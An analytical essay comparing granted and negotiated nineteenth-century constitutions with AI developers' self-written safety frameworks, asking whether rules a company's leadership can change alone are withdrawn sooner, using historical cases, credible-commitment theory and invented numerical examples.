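# Octroi and pact: are AI safety rules imposed by a developer's leadership more fragile than negotiated ones?

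## Granted and agreed constitutions, and the safety rules of AI developers

King Louis XVIII issued the Constitutional Charter of 4 June 1814, France's constitution after the fall of Napoleon, on his own authority. Legal historians treat it as the model of the granted constitution, or octroi, which a monarch gives his subjects without a representative body as co-author. A pact, by contrast, is a constitution that a monarch and an assembly agree on together. Since 2023, many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety rules for themselves, and most of those rules look like octrois, because a company's leadership wrote them and can change them. The worry is that the leadership can also withdraw them. Nineteenth-century politicians had the same worry about kings, and the long record of their constitutions can help us check whether it is justified.

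### The Charter of 1814

Louis could have had the throne on other terms. After the allied armies entered Paris on 31 March 1814, Napoleon's Senate deposed him and, on 6 April, approved a constitution of 29 articles. Sellin (2017) explains in *European Monarchies from 1814 to 1906* that two articles mattered most to Louis. Under Article 2, the French people "freely called" him to the throne, which implied that they could have chosen someone else. Under Article 29, the constitution would go to a referendum, and Louis would become "King of the French" only after swearing an oath on it and signing it. If he had signed, he would have held the crown by contract with the nation.

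He refused, but was careful not to say so outright. In a declaration of 2 May from Saint-Ouen, on the edge of Paris, he wrote that the foundations of the Senate's text were good but that many articles showed signs of hurried drafting. He conveyed his refusal in the heading, where he called himself King of France and Navarre by the grace of God. In his view he had already been king for nineteen years, so the Senate could not make him king.

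A committee of 22, including senators and legislators, began work on 22 May under Louis's chancellor. Within a week it had turned the draft constitution into a *charte*, the old word for a document by which a king conferred privileges. The members also influenced its terms. Louis wanted the sole right to propose laws, but most of the committee opposed him, and the two chambers gained a right to petition him for a bill. On 4 June he proclaimed the Charter before both chambers, neither of which voted on it.

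The preamble ends with the formula that gave the octroi its name. Louis grants the Charter by the free exercise of his royal authority, "tant pour nous que pour nos successeurs et à toujours" (for himself, for his successors and for ever). Gerkrath, in *Are octroyed Constitutions of the 19th century to be considered as imposed Constitutions?*, points out that the Charter contained no procedure for its own amendment, so the king's promise was the only tangible obstacle to changing it. Louis changed it by royal ordinance in the summer of 1815. The original Charter lasted until the revolution of 1830.

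### Octroi, pact and constituent power

Gerkrath describes an octroyed constitution as the result of an authoritarian or paternalistic process that a monarch conducts unilaterally. The monarch holds the constituent power in fact and exercises it without the direct involvement of a body representing the people. He thereby gives up part of his exclusive authority, in theory of his own accord and irrevocably. Nineteenth-century German jurists contrasted this *oktroyierte Verfassung* with the *paktierte Verfassung*, which a monarch and a parliament conclude as a pact.

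Constituent power is the authority to make a constitution, as opposed to the powers that a king, a minister or a deputy holds under one. In 1814 the Senate claimed it for the nation and Louis claimed it for himself, so the two sides agreed on much of the content but had no document they could both sign. *Granted Constitutions* (Lacchè 2013) recounts that Count Beugnot, the official who wrote the Charter's preamble, advised the king to allow no deliberation that made him dependent on the nation's will, least of all on constituent power. The dispute was still going in January 1822, when the liberal deputy Benjamin Constant told the Chamber that all powers in France came from the Charter, and members on the right called back that they came from the king. Ten weeks later a new statute made it an offence to criticise the octroi.

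The monarchical principle is the doctrine that a king keeps all state power even under a constitution, and that the chambers merely take part in exercising it. Sellin finds its first statement in Beugnot's preamble. On this view, a constitution regulates only how the king uses power that remains his, so he can argue that he is entitled to revise the constitution he granted.

Some kings who granted a constitution could not lawfully revise it alone. In the German constitutional monarchies, the prevailing legal opinion was that a constitution, once granted, bound the monarch who had granted it. According to Gerkrath, many of the granted constitutions there required a two-thirds majority in both chambers for any amendment. There is good reason to expect that how long a rule lasts depends more on who can change it than on whether one party wrote it alone.

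The king also acted less independently than the formula suggests. Gerkrath calls the octroi "a royal ruse and a constitutional bluff". The allies had made clear in 1814 that they would not leave France until it had a constitutional government, and Louis's counsellors pressed him to grant a constitution before he had to accept one from others. In Prussia the king had promised to agree a constitution with an elected parliament, but his ministers persuaded him to impose one in December 1848. Both chambers then revised and accepted it, and the king confirmed the result in January 1850, which makes it hard to classify as either granted or agreed. The preamble to the Bayonne Statute of 1808, Napoleon's constitution for Spain, presents it as a pact between the king and his people, though in substance Napoleon imposed it. A preamble is therefore poor evidence of who could have blocked a constitution.

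### Safety frameworks and who may change them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve frameworks, defines them as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

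Most of these documents use if-then rules. The developer names a capability that would make severe harm more likely, such as the ability to help a novice produce a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer applies stronger safeguards before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. The company does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing each step.

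METR identified nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve companies include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a provision for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often testing happens, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Four companies therefore provide for changing their rules but name no circumstance in which they would stop development.

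The companies control changes to their own safety rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who hold no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic described the same division of roles when it announced the first version of the policy in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. At G42, an Abu Dhabi company, a governance board of four company officers proposes updates. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, with Astra close to the Critical threshold,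 as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from 2026. Louis XVIII promised that his charter would last for ever, whereas Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" and tells readers to expect updates. A company that says it will revise its rules breaks no promise when it does, but outsiders can rely less on any one version.

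A granted rule is a safety rule that a developer's leadership adopts and can change alone. An agreed rule is one whose terms the leadership settled with a counterparty, meaning someone outside the leadership, such as staff, a regulator or the people the technology affects. Legal historians developed the older vocabulary for kings, so applying it to companies is an analogy that will fit imperfectly in places. A developer may also write a "constitution" to shape a model's character, as Anthropic does for its Claude models, but that document guides the model's behaviour, while a safety framework governs the company's conduct.

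### Four forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal of a rule here means repeal, weakening by amendment, use of an escape clause, or neglect. Repeal is the easiest to recognize, as when Emperor Franz Joseph repealed the Austrian constitution of March 1849 on the last day of 1851.

A rule weakened by amendment stays in force but requires less. Williams and Freund give an example in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic moved a demanding future security standard from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

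An escape clause lets the author of a rule set it aside in stated circumstances without changing the text. The earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had one. Williams and Freund note that the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the clause, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

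Neglect is the hardest of the four to see from the text alone. The constitution that Lithuania's president granted in 1928 lasted ten years but was largely unapplied. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had made the Seoul promise but had not published a safety framework as of December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

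A fair comparison has to count all four, because granted and agreed rules are likely to fail in different ways. A leadership that can amend its rule at will has little reason to break it, and its retreats will appear as dated entries in a change log. A ruler who needs consent and cannot get it may bypass the rule. William III did so as Grand Duke of Luxembourg in 1856, when he dissolved the chamber on his own authority and promulgated a revised constitution in breach of the amendment procedure. Counting only lawful amendments would miss that breach and make the Luxembourg rule look more durable than it was.

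Someone would also need to judge whether each amendment in the tally weakens a rule, since plenty strengthen it or merely tidy it. That judgement is not always easy. Williams and Freund write that they first reacted rather negatively to the February 2026 version and grew more positive on closer reading.

### Five levels of counterparty power

Rules described as "negotiated" all came out of talks, but they differ in how much power the other side had once the talks ended. The table sorts counterparties by what they can do if a rule's author changes his mind.

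| Level | What the counterparty can do | AI example | Constitutional example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | Nothing | G42's own officers propose updates to its framework | Portugal, 1826: Pedro IV and one counsellor wrote the charter in a few days |
| Consulted | Give advice that the author may disregard | Anthropic's board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the policy | Spain, 1808: Napoleon put his draft before an assembly of notables |
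| Signed | Hold the author to his word in public | Developers accepted the Seoul commitments at an international summit | Netherlands, 1814: six hundred notables met in Amsterdam and adopted the text |
| Must consent to changes | Block an amendment | Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers | Bavaria, 1818: an amendment needed two thirds of both chambers |
| Can enforce | Compel the author to comply | California obliges large developers by law to comply with the frameworks they publish | German Confederation, 1820: a federal assembly had to see that every member state had a constitution |

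The Spanish notables and the Bavarian chambers could both truthfully have said that they had discussed the constitution with their ruler, but only the Bavarians could have stopped him from altering it. Napoleon invited 175 notables to Bayonne, and 75 came, rising to 91 for the final session. They could comment on the draft before he issued it. In Bavaria, slightly more than a third of either chamber could keep a clause in force against the king's wishes.

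A counterparty's power also varies from one decision to the next. Since April 2026 Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for the outside experts who review its risk reports, and the Trust can request such a review. The Trust still only advises on changes to the policy itself, so its veto over the choice of reviewers is a partial AI example of the fourth level.

A state can have the power to enforce a company's safety rules without the power to block changes to them, so the company still largely sets the terms. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, which leaves the drafting to the developer. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and says it will update the framework as its processes and the legal requirements change.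 OpenAI (2026) keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law demands.

The German chambers were in the reverse position. They could refuse an amendment, but they had no court to which they could take a breach, because contemporaries regarded judicial review as incompatible with the monarchical principle. The federal assembly was supposed to fill part of that gap, since subjects could in theory complain to it if their state failed to establish a constitution. Gerkrath judges that this meant little in practice while Austria and Prussia, the leading members, had no constitutions themselves.

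The fourth level divides the table for this question, because an author whose counterparty must consent cannot lawfully change the rule alone. An author can still do so when the counterparty has no role, gives advice or holds a signature, and also when a regulator has the power to enforce whatever the current text is.

The rules being compared also need to make the same demands. Leaders may well grant only rules that constrain them little, while a counterparty with bargaining power will press for stricter ones. If a mild granted rule then outlasted a strict agreed one, the difference might come from the strictness rather than from who could change the text. The comparison is therefore whether, of two rules with the same content, the one its author can change alone is withdrawn sooner, with withdrawal in any of its four forms counting as failure.

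## The case that rules written by one party are easily withdrawn

Karl Theodor Welcker, a liberal German jurist, wrote in the political encyclopedia he edited with Karl von Rotteck that a merely granted constitution is no constitution at all. Lacchè, who quotes the line from an 1864 volume, notes that the German verb *oktroyieren* is stronger than its French original and suggests imposing more than granting. According to Gerkrath, most of Welcker's contemporaries disagreed with him and accepted that granted constitutions were constitutions. People now make a similar complaint about the safety rules of AI companies.

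In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher revisited the prediction in 2026, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and thought events were bearing it out. Hermle and Leicht argued that a leading model can cost billions of dollars to train, and that the investors and computing suppliers who fund it will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into their returns. Even a company that starts out caring mostly about safety then has to maximise profit, or it loses the resources it needs to keep up.

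The argument that would justify both judgements is that someone who makes a rule alone can also withdraw it alone. At some point, keeping the rule will be worse for him than breaking it. He will then withdraw it, unless somebody else can make withdrawing it worse for him. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. A promise is credible if the person who made it will still find it worth keeping when the time comes.

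### Who can unmake a rule

The Austrian emperor granted a constitution on 25 April 1848. His government declared it provisional three weeks later, and he withdrew it in July. He needed nobody's consent to do so, and Franz Joseph needed none to repeal the constitution that followed.

Someone who both writes and interprets a rule may not have to repeal it to escape it. Article 14 of the French Charter let the king issue any ordinances needed to execute the laws and keep the state secure. In July 1830, Charles X, Louis XVIII's brother and successor, used it to overcome a hostile majority in the Chamber of Deputies. His minister Polignac argued that no government could survive without the right to protect itself, and that the measures were within the spirit of the Charter though outside the legal order. Lacchè thinks they violated both its letter and its spirit. But Gerkrath explains that the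 king was the only authoritative interpreter of a granted constitution.

However, this argument applies only to authors who keep the power to amend and interpret their rules, as the leaders of AI developers mostly have. The king of Bavaria, by contrast, granted a constitution that he could not amend without the chambers' consent, and so in effect created his own counterparty.

### Why keeping a rule becomes expensive

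James I of England sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. The sales brought in £90,000 by 1614. He then cut the price and sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 a baronetcy cost £220. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, cite this as one of many promises that the Stuart kings broke when they ran short of money.

The main example is royal debt. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown lowered the rate to 8 per cent on its own authority, and it repaid the principal only in 1628. It treated its lenders much the same way over the loans of 1604, 1611 and 1625.

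The usual explanation for why a king repays a loan when nobody can make him is that he will want to borrow again. In many simple models of repeated dealings, the prospect of future loans is enough to make a borrower repay. North and Weingast accept this and cite research showing that medieval rulers mostly repaid their debts, but they point to two circumstances in which concern for reputation fails to ensure repayment.

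A king's concern for his reputation as a borrower stops protecting his lenders in two situations, both when they most need that protection. The first is war. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about the terms on which he can borrow in ten years, so he values the money he can keep today more than the loans he will lose later. The second is the arrival of a new lender. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and he no longer depended on Jewish lenders.

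Gallagher quotes two people at Anthropic who describe a comparable pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities in question. Any model that crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

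They were explaining why their company had loosened a rule, so they had some reason to stress how little choice it had. But Karnofsky's remark also suggests that when a rule depends on a test result, pressure may distort the test first, without any change to the rule's text.

The premise does not cover rules that demand so little that keeping them never becomes burdensome. Those could last indefinitely without any counterparty. Where the burden does vary, even a small chance of withdrawal each year adds up to near certainty over enough years, so the interesting question is how soon a rule fails.

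### What Parliament added after 1688

North and Weingast argue that the same rule has different effects depending on whether the sovereign can easily revise it. A ruler can make his commitments credible by behaving responsibly until people trust him, or by accepting constraints that leave him no room to break his word. They think rulers have very seldom managed the first, mainly because they eventually needed money too badly to keep behaving responsibly.

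England had already tried written limits in 1624, when Parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies, which barred the Crown from selling monopolies over existing trades. The Crown evaded the statute, and could keep doing so as long as it did not depend on Parliament for revenue. The king's opponents could not rely on the courts to enforce it either, because the king paid the judges and could remove them. The Stuarts dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against the Crown.

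After the Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to major changes of policy, including changes to the terms of its loans. Parliament regained the exclusive right to raise new taxes and acquired the right to audit government spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. From the 1690s, Parliament earmarked new taxes for the interest on each long-term loan, so the king could no longer decide each year whether to pay it. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's explicit consent.

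William had good reasons to accept this. Parliament had helped to remove one king in the 1640s and another in 1688, so he could believe it might remove him too. In return, Parliament agreed to vote enough taxes to put the government on a sound financial footing. With that money and the loans it supported, he could fight a major war against France. A ruler may therefore gain from giving others the power to punish him, because they will lend to him on terms they would not offer one who answers to nobody.

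In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or between 2 and 3 per cent of national output. By 1697 it owed nearly £17 million, about 40 per cent. Before the Revolution the Crown had paid between 6 and 30 per cent interest on small, short-term loans. The government's first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, cost 14 per cent, those of the late 1690s between 6 and 8 per cent, and those of the 1730s 3 per cent. A borrower who takes on far more debt would normally expect to pay a higher rate. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to think the government much less likely to default.

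That seems right, but it is harder to say which part of the settlement reassured lenders. Parliament could now block a default, but it also gave the king a steady income, so he had less need to default. Either change alone might have lowered interest rates, and we cannot separate their effects using one country's history. Rates also did not fall immediately. In March 1694 the government was still paying 14 per cent on one large loan, though it paid 8 per cent on another, so some lenders probably wanted to see the new arrangements work before they trusted them. North and Weingast accept that economic conditions also helped the debt to grow, but doubt that these can explain such a sudden change.

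### How a public text helps people resist together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, none of whom can remove a king alone, and whose differing positions make coordination harder.

As an invented example, suppose that a ruler takes 3 from the merchants and nothing from the landowners. The two groups can stop him only if both resist, and each loses 1 by resisting. Stopping him would leave the merchants 2 better off and the landowners 1 worse off, so the landowners will help only if they expect the merchants to do the same for them later. Both groups also have to agree that the ruler has done something worth resisting, or each will wait for the other to act.

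James II made this problem unusually easy for his opponents to solve. In the 1680s the Crown issued many boroughs new charters that shut out the opposition Whigs. Those boroughs sent 104 members to Parliament, and only one was a Whig. While the Crown hurt only the Whigs, its supporters had little reason to object. Between 1686 and 1688 James turned on those supporters as well, and they joined the Whigs to remove him.

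A public text can help when the ruler is more careful, because everyone can check his conduct against the same words. In the Revolution Settlement and the Declaration of Rights, the victors of 1688 set out what conduct would put a future king's throne at risk. But a text does not guarantee that anybody will act on it. When the King of Hanover abolished his kingdom's constitution in 1837, federal law already allowed constitutions in force to be changed only by constitutional means. Seven professors at Göttingen publicly declared the abolition unlawful. Gerkrath reports that all seven lost their posts and three were banished.

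The text does not have to be negotiated, either. The French liberals who opposed Charles X in 1830 appealed to a Charter that his brother had granted, and the revolution that followed cost Charles his throne. The theory requires that officials find it in their own interest to respect the limit, which Weingast calls a self-enforcing equilibrium. A granted text can meet that condition if enough people are ready to defend it.

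### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that each year the gain from breaking a rule is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and that the rule's author loses reputation worth 60 if he breaks it. He breaks it only when the gain exceeds 60, so the rule survives a given year with probability 0.6. If the years are independent, the chance that it survives five years is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

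A counterparty changes this calculation. If it responds to a breach with probability 0.6 and each response imposes a loss of 50, the author expects to lose 0.6 × 50 = 30 on top of the 60, so he breaks the rule only when the gain exceeds 90. The rule's chance of surviving one year rises to 0.9, and its chance of surviving five years rises to 0.59. The average time until withdrawal rises from two and a half years to ten.

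The table gives the five-year figure when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Reputation alone | With the counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| The counterparty responds with probability 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The author knows in advance whether the counterparty will respond | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| In one of the five years, the author cares half as much about reputation | 0.04 | 0.39 |
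| The highest possible gain rises by 20 each year | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A counterparty gives a rule very little protection if it seldom responds to a withdrawal, and none if it never does. It also protects the rule better if its responses are hard to predict, because an author who knows in which years it won't respond will wait for one of them to withdraw the rule.

The row with the bad year corresponds to the king at war. In that year a reputation worth 60 counts for only 30, so if nothing else restrains the author, the rule has a 0.3 chance of surviving the year. The counterparty's penalty still counts in full if it comes soon enough to matter to the author, and it doubles that chance to 0.6. North and Weingast likewise say that institutions complement reputation and do not replace it.

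The last row may be the most relevant to AI. Gallagher expects the pressure to weaken commitments to grow as the commercial stakes rise. If so, a penalty that deters a developer today will deter it less each year. Unless the penalty grows too, even a rule with a fairly strong counterparty will then probably fail within five years.

In this example, the counterparty matters only because it adds 30 to the expected loss from breaking the rule. Greater damage to reputation would have the same effect, and so would a fine from a regulator who had no part in writing the rule.

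### What a counterparty could add

If negotiated rules do last longer, the counterparty must be changing something in this calculation. There are five likely candidates:

- **Consent to changes.** An author who needs consent cannot quietly amend a rule that has become inconvenient. He has to persuade the counterparty or break the rule openly. Consent also leaves room for sensible changes, since the two sides can agree on one that benefits both. The English Crown could still act in a crisis after 1688, as long as Parliament went along.
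- **Standing to complain.** A counterparty may have the right to take a breach to somebody who can rule on it. After 1688, people with a claim against the Crown could go before judges whom the king could not dismiss. AI developers have nothing similar. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles a dispute over whether a developer has met its own framework before the model ships.
- **Information.** Nobody can punish a breach they do not know about. Parliament's right to audit royal spending made a response more likely, which in the worked example means a probability closer to 0.6 than to 0.1. For a safety framework, the most valuable information would be about the tests, given the pressure that Karnofsky described.
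- **A common signal for resistance.** Negotiations can leave several groups with the same understanding of what counts as a breach. If the author then crosses the line, each group has more reason to expect that the others will act. A published text that nobody negotiated can do some of this work too.
- **A sense of ownership.** People may defend a rule more readily because they helped to write it. Staff who had negotiated a safety rule with their leadership, for instance, might refuse to help break it, even if the rule gave them no formal power.

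The claim that people are more likely to keep rules they chose themselves is the hardest to support with the theory of credible commitment, which deals with costs and benefits and barely covers who wrote the rules. The effect is also hard to observe, because people who choose a rule may be the sort who would have kept it anyway. A fair test would have to place similar people under identical rules, letting some choose the rule and imposing it on the rest.

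## The case that authorship matters less than interest and enforcement

In the worked example, a counterparty made a rule last longer only by making it harder to withdraw. That gives a reason to doubt that authorship matters. If a rule's survival depends on its author's interests and on whoever can punish him, it hardly matters whether he wrote it alone. Four separate arguments support this view, and a person could accept some without the others. Anthropic's 2026 argument about competition between developers differs because it favours agreements among rivals over promises made alone.

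### Grants made under pressure

The French liberal Charles de Rémusat wrote in 1829 that it mattered little that the throne had dictated the Charter, because the throne "was not free not to dictate it". Ferreira quotes the remark in *Les équivoques du « constitutionnalisme octroyé »* and calls the Charter a forced concession. Louis XVIII had described this approach in 1799, fifteen years before he granted the Charter. He wrote that a wise government should find out what the people want and give way when their wishes are reasonable, but always act on its own initiative. If he gave up in advance everything the people disliked, he would be telling them that he wanted only as much authority as they chose to leave him.

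Gerkrath extends this to octrois in general. He calls them a constitutional bluff because, he argues, no monarch granted a constitution purely of his own free will and most grants were not truly unilateral. Tsar Alexander I gave Poland a constitution in 1815 because the Congress of Vienna had obliged him to. A treaty required the members of the German Confederation to establish constitutions, and the preamble to Luxembourg's 1841 constitution refers to this duty. In Bohemia in 1871, people asked the emperor for an octroi and regarded it as meeting their own demands. Some scholars even distinguish a constitution's author from its writer, arguing that the king merely wrote down what the nation, the true author, had accepted.

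Subjects could also bring a granted constitution closer to an agreement afterwards by electing deputies who worked under it, which gave it at least their implicit consent. When King Carlo Alberto of Sardinia granted the Statuto Albertino in March 1848, observers immediately tried to reinterpret it as an agreement between king and parliament. The constitutional lawyer Yasuo Hasebe, whom Gerkrath quotes, concludes that how a constitution was made, and in whose name, matters little to its legitimacy.

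Gerkrath disagrees and thinks a constitution's origin still matters, though only alongside other sources of legitimacy, such as its content. Constitutions granted by a ruler started with a weak claim to popular consent and had to acquire a stronger one over time. But Gerkrath and Hasebe are arguing about legitimacy, which makes a constitution last longer only if the people who accept it will also defend it.

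AI developers also wrote their safety frameworks under outside influence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks people who joined because of one of the company's responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

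Gerkrath is probably right that few of the rulers who granted constitutions did so voluntarily. The best reply is that the pressure that produces a rule may not last long enough to protect it. In February 1848 the rulers of Tuscany and the Two Sicilies granted constitutions to subdue popular uprisings, and neither constitution lasted long. A parliament whose consent the ruler needs keeps its veto after an uprising ends. Recruits to an AI developer have no veto, and they may ask about different things next year.

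### Grants that bind their author

The prevailing German view was that a granted constitution bound the king who had granted it. Article 56 of the Vienna Final Act of 1820, which completed the German Confederation's basic law, supported this view. The article protected constitutions "in recognized validity", meaning those that a state actually applied. According to Gerkrath, the drafters chose the phrase so that nobody could use the article to revive laws that had lapsed under absolutism.

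Under international law, a state can also bind itself by a unilateral promise. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and several ministers said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The International Court of Justice ruled in the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974) that these statements bound France. France had signed nothing with either country and received nothing in return, and neither country had accepted the promise. It was enough that France had spoken publicly and intended to bind itself, because other states could then rely on its good faith.

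The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted Guiding Principles on such declarations in 2006. The last principle bars a state from arbitrarily revoking a binding declaration. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms on revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

The principles cover only states, but they offer a sensible way to think about a company's promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The old policy's terms favour the company, which had reserved the right to revise it and included an escape clause.

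Outsiders' reliance counts against it. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct it and that some people have since lost trust in its commitments. A change of circumstances is harder to establish. Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory political climate, but Karnofsky writes that this was old news by then and that the revision's main purpose was to fix flaws in the policy's design.

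A grant can also restrain its author without the law. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, noting that he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year. He also credits the old version with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into giving help that the developer has forbidden). That work needed busy people in many departments, who cooperated partly because everyone knew the company had publicly set itself the goal. He thinks the prospect that "the company will be embarrassed" and its leadership annoyed is a strong incentive in itself.

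Still, a year's delay did not stop the change, and Karnofsky would like somewhat less friction next time. Legal duties are similarly weak if nobody insists on them. Portugal's charter of 1826 allowed no amendment to its constitutional provisions for four years, and after that required three readings in the chamber of deputies and final approval by the next legislature. Of the four amending acts Portugal passed between 1852 and 1907, only the 1885 act strictly followed this procedure.

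The International Court of Justice has also given a reason to be careful about treating a public statement as a binding promise. In the *Frontier Dispute* case (1986), it declined to hold Mali to its president's remark to a news agency about accepting a ruling on the border with Burkina Faso, noting that the two countries could have bound themselves by an ordinary agreement. Similarly, an AI developer that wants to bind itself can usually find someone to sign a contract with, so its choice of a policy it can rewrite suggests that it wanted to remain free to change its commitments.

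### Signatures without an enforcer

In the worked example, if the counterparty never responds to a breach, the agreed rule lasts no longer than the granted one. Both last two and a half years on average and have an 8% chance of surviving five. James I agreed terms with the Londoners who lent him money in 1617, but he still refused to repay them. An enforcer can protect even a rule that its author wrote alone, as California does when it requires developers to comply with frameworks they drafted themselves.

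This result assumes that breaking a signed promise does no more damage to the author's reputation than breaking an unsigned one. If breaking a signed promise did damage of 70 rather than 60, because the author had let down somebody in particular, the rule's chance of surviving a year without any enforcer would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Its chance of surviving five years would double to 0.17, and its average life would rise to 3.3 years. A signed promise can also define what counts as a breach and who may complain about one, which would help anyone who later gained the power to enforce the rule.

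But the effect could run the other way. If twenty companies sign the same promise and several break it, the next company to break it may attract less attention than if it had broken a promise of its own. A reputational penalty of 50 would cut the five-year figure to 0.03. A signature probably makes some difference, but we can't tell from the model alone how large the difference is or which way it runs.

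### What negotiation can cost

A rule that lasts longer may also demand less. Suppose a strict rule lasts two and a half years on average, and a rule one-fifth as strict lasts ten. If protection is proportional to strictness, the strict rule provides 2.5 units and the milder one provides 10 × 0.2 = 2. The milder rule would have to be at least a quarter as strict to provide as much protection.

Karnofsky gives some reason to think that negotiating with governments would dilute safety rules. He has found that the people who matter in policy discussions "care enormously" about which practices are feasible without unduly slowing the AI industry. He writes that it is much easier for regulation to require what developers already do than what none of them does yet. By early 2026 he had seen nothing close to a law that required specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in stated circumstances, although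 Anthropic's earlier policy had contained both, at least on paper.

The calculation changes if the danger grows over time, as many people expect it to with AI. Suppose the danger at any moment is proportional to the time since the rule began, and each rule lasts exactly its average life. The strict rule then provides 2.5² ÷ 2, or about 3.1 units of protection, while the mild one provides 0.2 × 10² ÷ 2, or 10 units, because it remains in force during the later, more dangerous years.

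A strict written policy may also give less protection than it appears to. Karnofsky believed the old policy's later stages would require Anthropic to secure its models against theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without slowing or pausing development, potentially for years. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of the February 2026 version, cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that meeting the highest standard for this kind of security is "currently not possible".

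Karnofsky had assumed that companies would push back on targets they could not meet. For the new version, he and his colleagues asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it was feasible. Negotiation can therefore remove demands that would never have protected anybody, but it can also remove protective ones.

Whether negotiation weakens a rule presumably also depends on who is negotiating. The committee that worked on the French Charter in 1814 wanted tighter limits on the king than he did. People who would suffer from an AI accident have a similar reason to ask for stricter rules. A developer's competitors, however, might all prefer a rule that requires little of them.

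### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified loosening its policy in 2026 by arguing that a single developer can do little alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the overall risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic therefore commits itself only to what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, which it separates from its recommendations for the whole industry.

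In an invented example, each of two developers values the outcome at 3 if both stop, 1 if both continue, 4 if it continues alone and 0 if it stops alone. Each does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. A developer that promises to stop regardless of its rival gets 0, so it has a strong reason to withdraw the promise. But if the two sign an agreement with a penalty of 2 for continuing, stopping becomes the better choice for both.

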